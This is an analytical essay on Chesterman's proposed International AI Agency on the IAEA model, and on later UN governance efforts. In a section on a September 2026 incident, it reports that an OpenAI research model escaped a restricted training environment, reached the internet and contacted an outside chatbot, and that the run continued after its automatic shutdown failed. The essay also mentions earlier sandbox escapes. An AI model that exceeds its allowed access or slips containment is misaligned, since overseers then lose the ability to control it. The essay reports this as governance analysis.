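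Chesterman expects different political systems to want different kinds of transparency, so at the global level he asks only that AI systems be traceable to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had compared traceability to a flight recorder, which helps investigators after a crash. Chesterman prefers the comparison to a transponder, which lets controllers identify whose aircraft it is during flight.

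One way to do this is a public register. In September 2020, Helsinki and Amsterdam launched registers of the AI systems they use. Chesterman approves of this as disclosure by public bodies, but considers registers unworkable at scale because they might have to include every computer program. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, since states resisted an IAEA database of nuclear materials, partly to protect commercial information and partly because they feared blame if terrorists used material that came from them. The IAEA encourages national registers instead.

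Chesterman would rather have the systems identify themselves. They could do so actively, by giving notice of what they are, as the European Union requires of high-frequency trading algorithms, or passively, through a digital signature in their code that would be illegal to remove. He also mentions that passing transactions through a distributed ledger, a record that many computers maintain, would automate part of the registration.

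A signature would help with careless owners and ordinary disputes, but a criminal or an intelligence service would simply remove it. Chesterman accepts that sophisticated actors will get round any regime. Investigators would then have to work out who was behind a rogue system, a task he calls "challenging — perhaps impossible". The IAIA could at least gather reports of such systems and share them among states. The IAEA has run a similar database since 1995 for nuclear material missing from regulatory control.

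Belfield would register advanced chips instead of programs, giving each chip a unique identifier and auditing where it goes. This avoids the problem of scale, because there are far fewer advanced chips than programs and chips cannot be copied. But the victim of an attack wants to know who was running software on a chip, and the register would show only who owns it.

### Emergencies

The agency's last function would be to receive warnings of AI emergencies that threaten other countries and to coordinate the response, with states still doing most of the work. The model is the treaty that states adopted after Chernobyl. It obliges a state to notify the IAEA or the affected states of an accident that is likely to release radioactive material and may be of "radiological safety significance" elsewhere. The Soviet government did not raise the alarm promptly in 1986, and Chesterman expects a government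 to be even less forthcoming about AI if it thinks nobody will identify it as the source. He predicts that if states do not accept a similar duty to give notice before the first true AI emergency, they will probably accept it soon afterwards.

Countries can measure the nuclear fallout that reaches them. Swedish monitors, for example, detected the Chernobyl release before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. But the victim of an AI intrusion may notice nothing, as in the Medicare breach, so a treaty between states would work only if each state also required its companies to report such incidents.

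### Structure and size

Most international organisations are weak by design. Their member states keep the power to govern, and a secretariat handles the administration. Chesterman likes the IAEA because a small Board of Governors meets five times a year, appoints the agency's head and evaluates compliance, while the General Conference of all members meets only annually. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms.

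Reserving seats is a fairly mild way to accommodate the powerful, and an AI agency could do the same. Chesterman does not say how many seats the IAIA's board should have or who should fill them. He wants an expert body in which industry, academics and activists have some part, but he thinks it will have "teeth" only if it draws its authority from states.

Chesterman puts the IAEA's budget at about US$700 million and its staff at around 2,500, making it less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department. The agency cannot punish anyone, so in extreme cases it relies on the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Council has used the agency's expertise on North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Chesterman suggests that an AI emergency could also justify action by the Council.

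The UN Security Council could act, but the United States and China are permanent members and can veto any such action. The Council would therefore be least able to act against the two countries most likely to produce a dangerous system.

### Enforcement in practice

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) examined how the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies dealt with states that broke the rules. Iran had begun a secret nuclear programme by the early 2000s. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002, and that inspectors found Iran in violation only after that. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limits and extensive inspections. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept complying for a time, then began to reduce its compliance.

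Enforcement was less successful in the chemical weapons cases. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked stricter measures. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

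Wasil still sees some value in such agencies, because inspectors gave governments trustworthy information and an agreement that holds for a few decades might give researchers enough time to learn how to build advanced AI safely. Afina and Lewis rate the IAEA more highly, calling its safeguarding "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. This evidence suggests that the model is weakest at punishing violations, especially when the offender is a great power or is protected by one. Inspection has worked much better, so the model's usefulness for AI depends largely on whether AI development can be inspected.

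### Can anyone inspect AI?

Chesterman raises the main objection himself in his conclusion. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, while "AI" is an amorphous term for a huge range of applications. The IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and he concedes that weaponised AI will be neither. He answers only that some global mechanism is essential, which supports having an agency of some kind but not the claim that this one would work.

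Afina and Lewis conclude that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI. They point out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so controlling those materials physically prevents most countries from building one. The materials also leave such distinctive traces that a routine inspection can expose secret work. AI is mostly software with many civilian uses, and anyone can copy an open-source model.

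In a reply dated September 2024 and published online in July 2025, Belfield argues that although a finished model may be intangible, training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. By 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Only five to ten companies could afford to compete. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, fewer than for any of the goods that nuclear exporters control. Inspectors could therefore monitor large training runs much as the IAEA monitors uranium enrichment.

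This works well for the broad red line, because the systems most likely to escape control are probably among the largest. It does not help with the narrow one, because the software that lets a drone choose its own target does not need a five-gigawatt data centre.

Belfield also notes that the scheme relies on algorithms not improving a great deal. If they did, developers would need less computing power and the case for the scheme would be "much less motivating". Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Several governments had planned to start taking notice of models at that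 threshold, which Belfield describes as the emerging standard.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers can reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the computing power they needed the year before. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, it would occupy roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about four months, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An inspector could hardly miss that many chips. After three years of sixfold gains in efficiency, the same capability would take about 4.6 × 10²³ operations, or little more than a hundred chips for the same four months, and those would fit in an ordinary server room.

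Regulators can lower the threshold. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. At a rate of sixfold a year, a tenfold cut is enough for about fifteen months, and each further cut covers more developers who have less to hide.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic had spoken of most of its models, and its strongest ones may well have used more. McCandlish also described computing power as still an important basis for AI research, 凤凰网 reported. So inspectors could probably still find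 the first developer to reach a new level of capability. They would have a much harder time with those who follow a few years later, and a prohibition has to cover them as well.

Anthropic suggests examining the models directly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes a proposal to have independent evaluators work inside the companies, alongside tests of what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. An IAIA that worked this way would need access to company secrets as well as a map of data centres. States have resisted such access before. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information.

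### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

Chesterman wrote in 2021 that there was no immediate danger of an uncontrollable AI "in the sense of a sentient being". He gave computer viruses as examples of software that had already got out of control. Criminals were still using one of them, the MyDoom worm, fifteen years after its release.

On 20 September 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

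OpenAI paused some training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In October the company stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's (2026) *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a layered defence of alignment work, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

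A person did stop the model, and there are no reports that it resisted, so it was not uncontrollable. Nobody says that it was sentient either, so Chesterman's judgement still holds if read literally. But sentience was a poor test, because his own red line concerns systems that pose a real risk of being "uncontrollable or uncontainable", and a system can get through a gap in a filter without being sentient. It is hard to say whether this model crossed that line. One escape proves that the container was faulty, but an agency would need an agreed way to judge when repeated escapes mean that no available container is good enough.

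The incident probably would not have triggered Chesterman's proposed duty of notification either, because it did not clearly threaten harm in another country. An IAIA could have passed the technical details to other governments and developers, but his design gives it no power to halt a training run or decide when one may resume, decisions that OpenAI made itself in this case.

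## How the article was cited and how Chesterman's view changed

Other scholars have mainly taken up the article's proposal for an agency, the IAIA. Two literature reviews discuss this proposal but not the AI Ombudsperson or the law of state responsibility. This is unsurprising because one review covers nuclear precedents and the other new international institutions.

### Two reviews of the literature

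*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, excluding those that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. Hatz lists Chesterman's article among ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model. Hatz cites its opening pages for similarities between AI and nuclear technology, such as their origin in scientific breakthroughs. Page 202 is cited for differences, including the lack of a shared view of AI's dangers like the one that formed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

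Both sides can fairly cite the article, because Chesterman makes the comparison at the start and admits its limits in his conclusion. One of Hatz's citations is a little misleading, though, because it groups the article with two other works as showing that copying the IAEA directly would be inappropriate. Chesterman conceded many of the difficulties behind that view, but he still based the bargain, authority and structure of his proposed IAIA on the IAEA. Someone who knew the article only from that citation might think he opposed using the IAEA as a model.

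Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even if nobody can copy the institution. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and cautionary examples of failed schemes, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study the subject, but it does little to help a government decide whether to pay for an agency.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models by function. They put Chesterman's IAIA under the enforcement of standards or restrictions, alongside plans such as a global watchdog that could halt unlawful attempts to build general AI. Their summary of it includes the two red lines, the safety standards, the tracing of rogue systems, the emergency warnings and the governing board.

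Maas and Villalobos leave out the bargain, which Chesterman put first among the lessons from the IAEA, and they do not list the IAIA under their model for sharing a technology's benefits. This is understandable in a catalogue arranged by function, but the bargain is the main reason most states would have to join. They themselves note that an agency like the IAEA needs supportive treaties and specific incentives for participation.

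They also report the criticism that the IAIA's standards would take too long to develop. Chesterman expected them to develop gradually, as the IAEA's did. The IAEA began in 1957, adopted a safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation after the treaty of 1968 and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997, and AI developers are unlikely to wait forty years.

The model has nevertheless stayed popular. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the IAEA's safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, but argues that an AI agency would have nothing comparable to the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors can count.

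### Earlier and later calls for an agency

In 2019, before Chesterman proposed his agency, Nindler suggested a similar one, an international enforcement agency for AI research. Maas and Villalobos recount that Nindler took much of the agency's mission from the IAEA's statute, replacing "atomic energy" with "artificial intelligence", and suggested that the UN Security Council could back it with force in extreme cases.

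Chesterman preceded the best-known calls for an international AI body by about two years. His working paper dates from April 2021, and that August he made the case again in the magazine *Engineering and Technology*. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. That June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea of an AI watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

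There is no evidence that the founders or Guterres got the idea from Chesterman. The IAEA is an obvious model for anyone worried about a dangerous technology with peaceful uses. The proposals also differ, since the founders were concerned with superintelligence, while Chesterman covered it only in his broad red line and gave much of his attention to autonomous weapons.

The name "IAIA" does not prove influence either. Guest uses the same initials for an International Agency for Artificial Intelligence that would verify limits on AI training through inspections and mechanisms built into chips. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2025, to be convened by the UN and set up by 2028 after talks between the United States and China. Robinson may have known Chesterman's work, but the shared name is too generic to be strong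 evidence of that.

### "Silicon Sovereigns"

By 2025 Chesterman had become much more pessimistic. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews three books on the history of technology. One of them, by Waqar Zaidi, describes British and American campaigns to put aviation, and later atomic energy, under the control of international organisations. Both campaigns failed and left only more modest forms of oversight. Chesterman sees the same hope surviving "among a certain class of intellectuals" who want global experts to help govern AI, and his footnote lists his own 2021 magazine article as the first example.

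Chesterman repeats the limits of the nuclear analogy he gave in 2021 almost word for word, and now calls them "obvious". He adds that politics may be a larger problem, because there is "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" as the IAEA.

Chesterman cites paragraph 181 of *Governing AI for Humanity* as evidence for the lack of appetite. This is the final report of the United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in 2023, and it was published in September 2024. Chesterman discloses that he was the body's principal researcher when it drafted the report, so the citation is not independent support for his view.

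The Global Digital Compact is better evidence because all 193 UN member states themselves agreed to it, in September 2024. They committed to closer cooperation on AI, but Chesterman points out that the text does not mention an agency, although Guterres had been enthusiastic about one the year before. Instead, states asked him to propose an office that would use existing resources to "facilitate system-wide coordination".

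This shows only that an agency had too little support to be included in a text that every government would accept; some governments may have supported one. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated international institution for AI, according to a post on Völkerrechtsblog. But a state can want an institution without wanting inspectors in its own laboratories, so Chesterman's judgement about anything as elaborate as the IAEA is probably still right.

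### Public and private power

Chesterman also changed his view of who obstructs regulation. In 2021 he worried mostly about states, particularly the United States and China. In *Silicon Sovereigns* he argues that the most important divide may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. The research behind systems such as ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. He compares the influence of today's technology companies with that of the East India Company, which once controlled half of global trade and had its own army.

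The UN is badly placed to deal with such companies, because its members are states and it often resists direct participation by private firms. Chesterman gives the example of the General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024, which is not binding even on states and only "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws".

This is a more serious problem for the IAIA than he acknowledges. In his 2021 design, the agency gets its authority from its member states. If those states cannot control their own companies, the agency will not be able to either.

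Most of the remedies he considers in 2025 are domestic. Users might organise, as privacy campaigners did, and companies might have to disclose how much electricity and water their systems consume. He also thinks there is a strong argument that technology companies too big to regulate are too big. He sees a mismatch between "leverage and interest", because users who want AI companies restrained have little power over them, and the companies, which do have the power, don't want to limit their profits.

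His own evidence suggests that governments are less helpless than this implies. He notes that China broke up technology companies between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value, and doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such losses. If he is right, Western governments struggle to control these companies partly because they are unwilling to bear the losses.

In 2025, Chesterman still saw a case for global institutions, but he had given up hope that states would soon agree to one like the IAEA. He thought the biggest difference from the 1950s might be that Eisenhower spoke when people were still living with the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI had produced no comparable threat. He feared that institutions that could have helped prevent the first true AI emergency might not be set up in time to prevent even the second.

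### What the United Nations set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue tries to build agreement among countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, starting two days of talks among governments, companies, academics and civil society (Global Issues, 2026, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). The UN also has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

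These new UN bodies are much closer to the ones Chesterman rejected in 2021 than to the IAIA. He complained that the less ambitious proposals lacked both "normative teeth" and "the aspiration to universalism". The UN has partly fixed the second defect by giving every country a seat at the Global Dialogue. Its Advisory Body had examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that all seven G7 members belonged to every one, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. But the new bodies still lack teeth, because they assess evidence and hold discussions without checking that anyone complies with a ban.

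### The agency returns in 2026

On the day the dialogue opened, Chesterman raised the IAIA by name again in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). It responded to a newspaper article by Altman, who had called for a US-led forum and left out the UN. Chesterman's co-author, Wendy Hall, is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who had also been involved in the Advisory Body. She and Chesterman call the new UN bodies a serious start and want the next step to be a blueprint for an agency.

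Their IAIA would do less than the original. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments learn to regulate, and provide a trusted place to share information about the risks of the most advanced systems, but it would not license every model. It would build on an existing network of national AI institutes that is already developing shared ways to measure and evaluate AI.

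Chesterman and Hall keep the safety standards and information sharing from the 2021 design, but they propose no red lines or other prohibitions, and they mention neither autonomous weapons nor the IAEA. A short, co-written newspaper article is not enough to show that Chesterman has abandoned the bans, but this version of the agency would not need the inspections that made the first one so hard to imagine.

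He also changed his mind about how to begin. In 2021 he thought proposals to start with a less formal organisation and build on it later were too weak for the problem. In 2026 he and Hall write that "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". They would start with a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, and let it gain legitimacy over time. They list Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the states that could lead. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but would not delay the start for them.

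This fits his 2025 judgement fairly well, since a coalition that pools evidence is far less elaborate than the IAEA. It fits his concern about private power less well, because many of the leading AI companies are American and an agency without the United States would have no authority over them at home. Chesterman and Hall insist that voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority", but do not explain how their coalition would get that authority.

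Maas and Villalobos's literature review includes one possible answer. Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whether each country's regulation met international standards, with trade barriers against countries that failed. A coalition of large markets could pressure foreign companies this way, though it would risk a trade dispute with the United States.

The events of that September left it unclear who the main opponent of global regulation is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on AI developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that such warnings make international legal efforts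 to regulate AI urgent.

On 22 September Guterres urged the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. President Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected outright any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The companies' support required little of them, so it does not refute Chesterman's account of private power. But the clearest refusal came from the United States, one of the two governments he had worried about in 2021.

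Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chesterman made a similar prediction in 2021 about a duty to give warning. He and Hall now argue that if the world waits for a crisis before building serious international governance, "we will already have failed". Chatham House may well be right about when governments will act. If so, a modest agency that already had staff, data and agreed tests would be more useful in a crisis than a blueprint.
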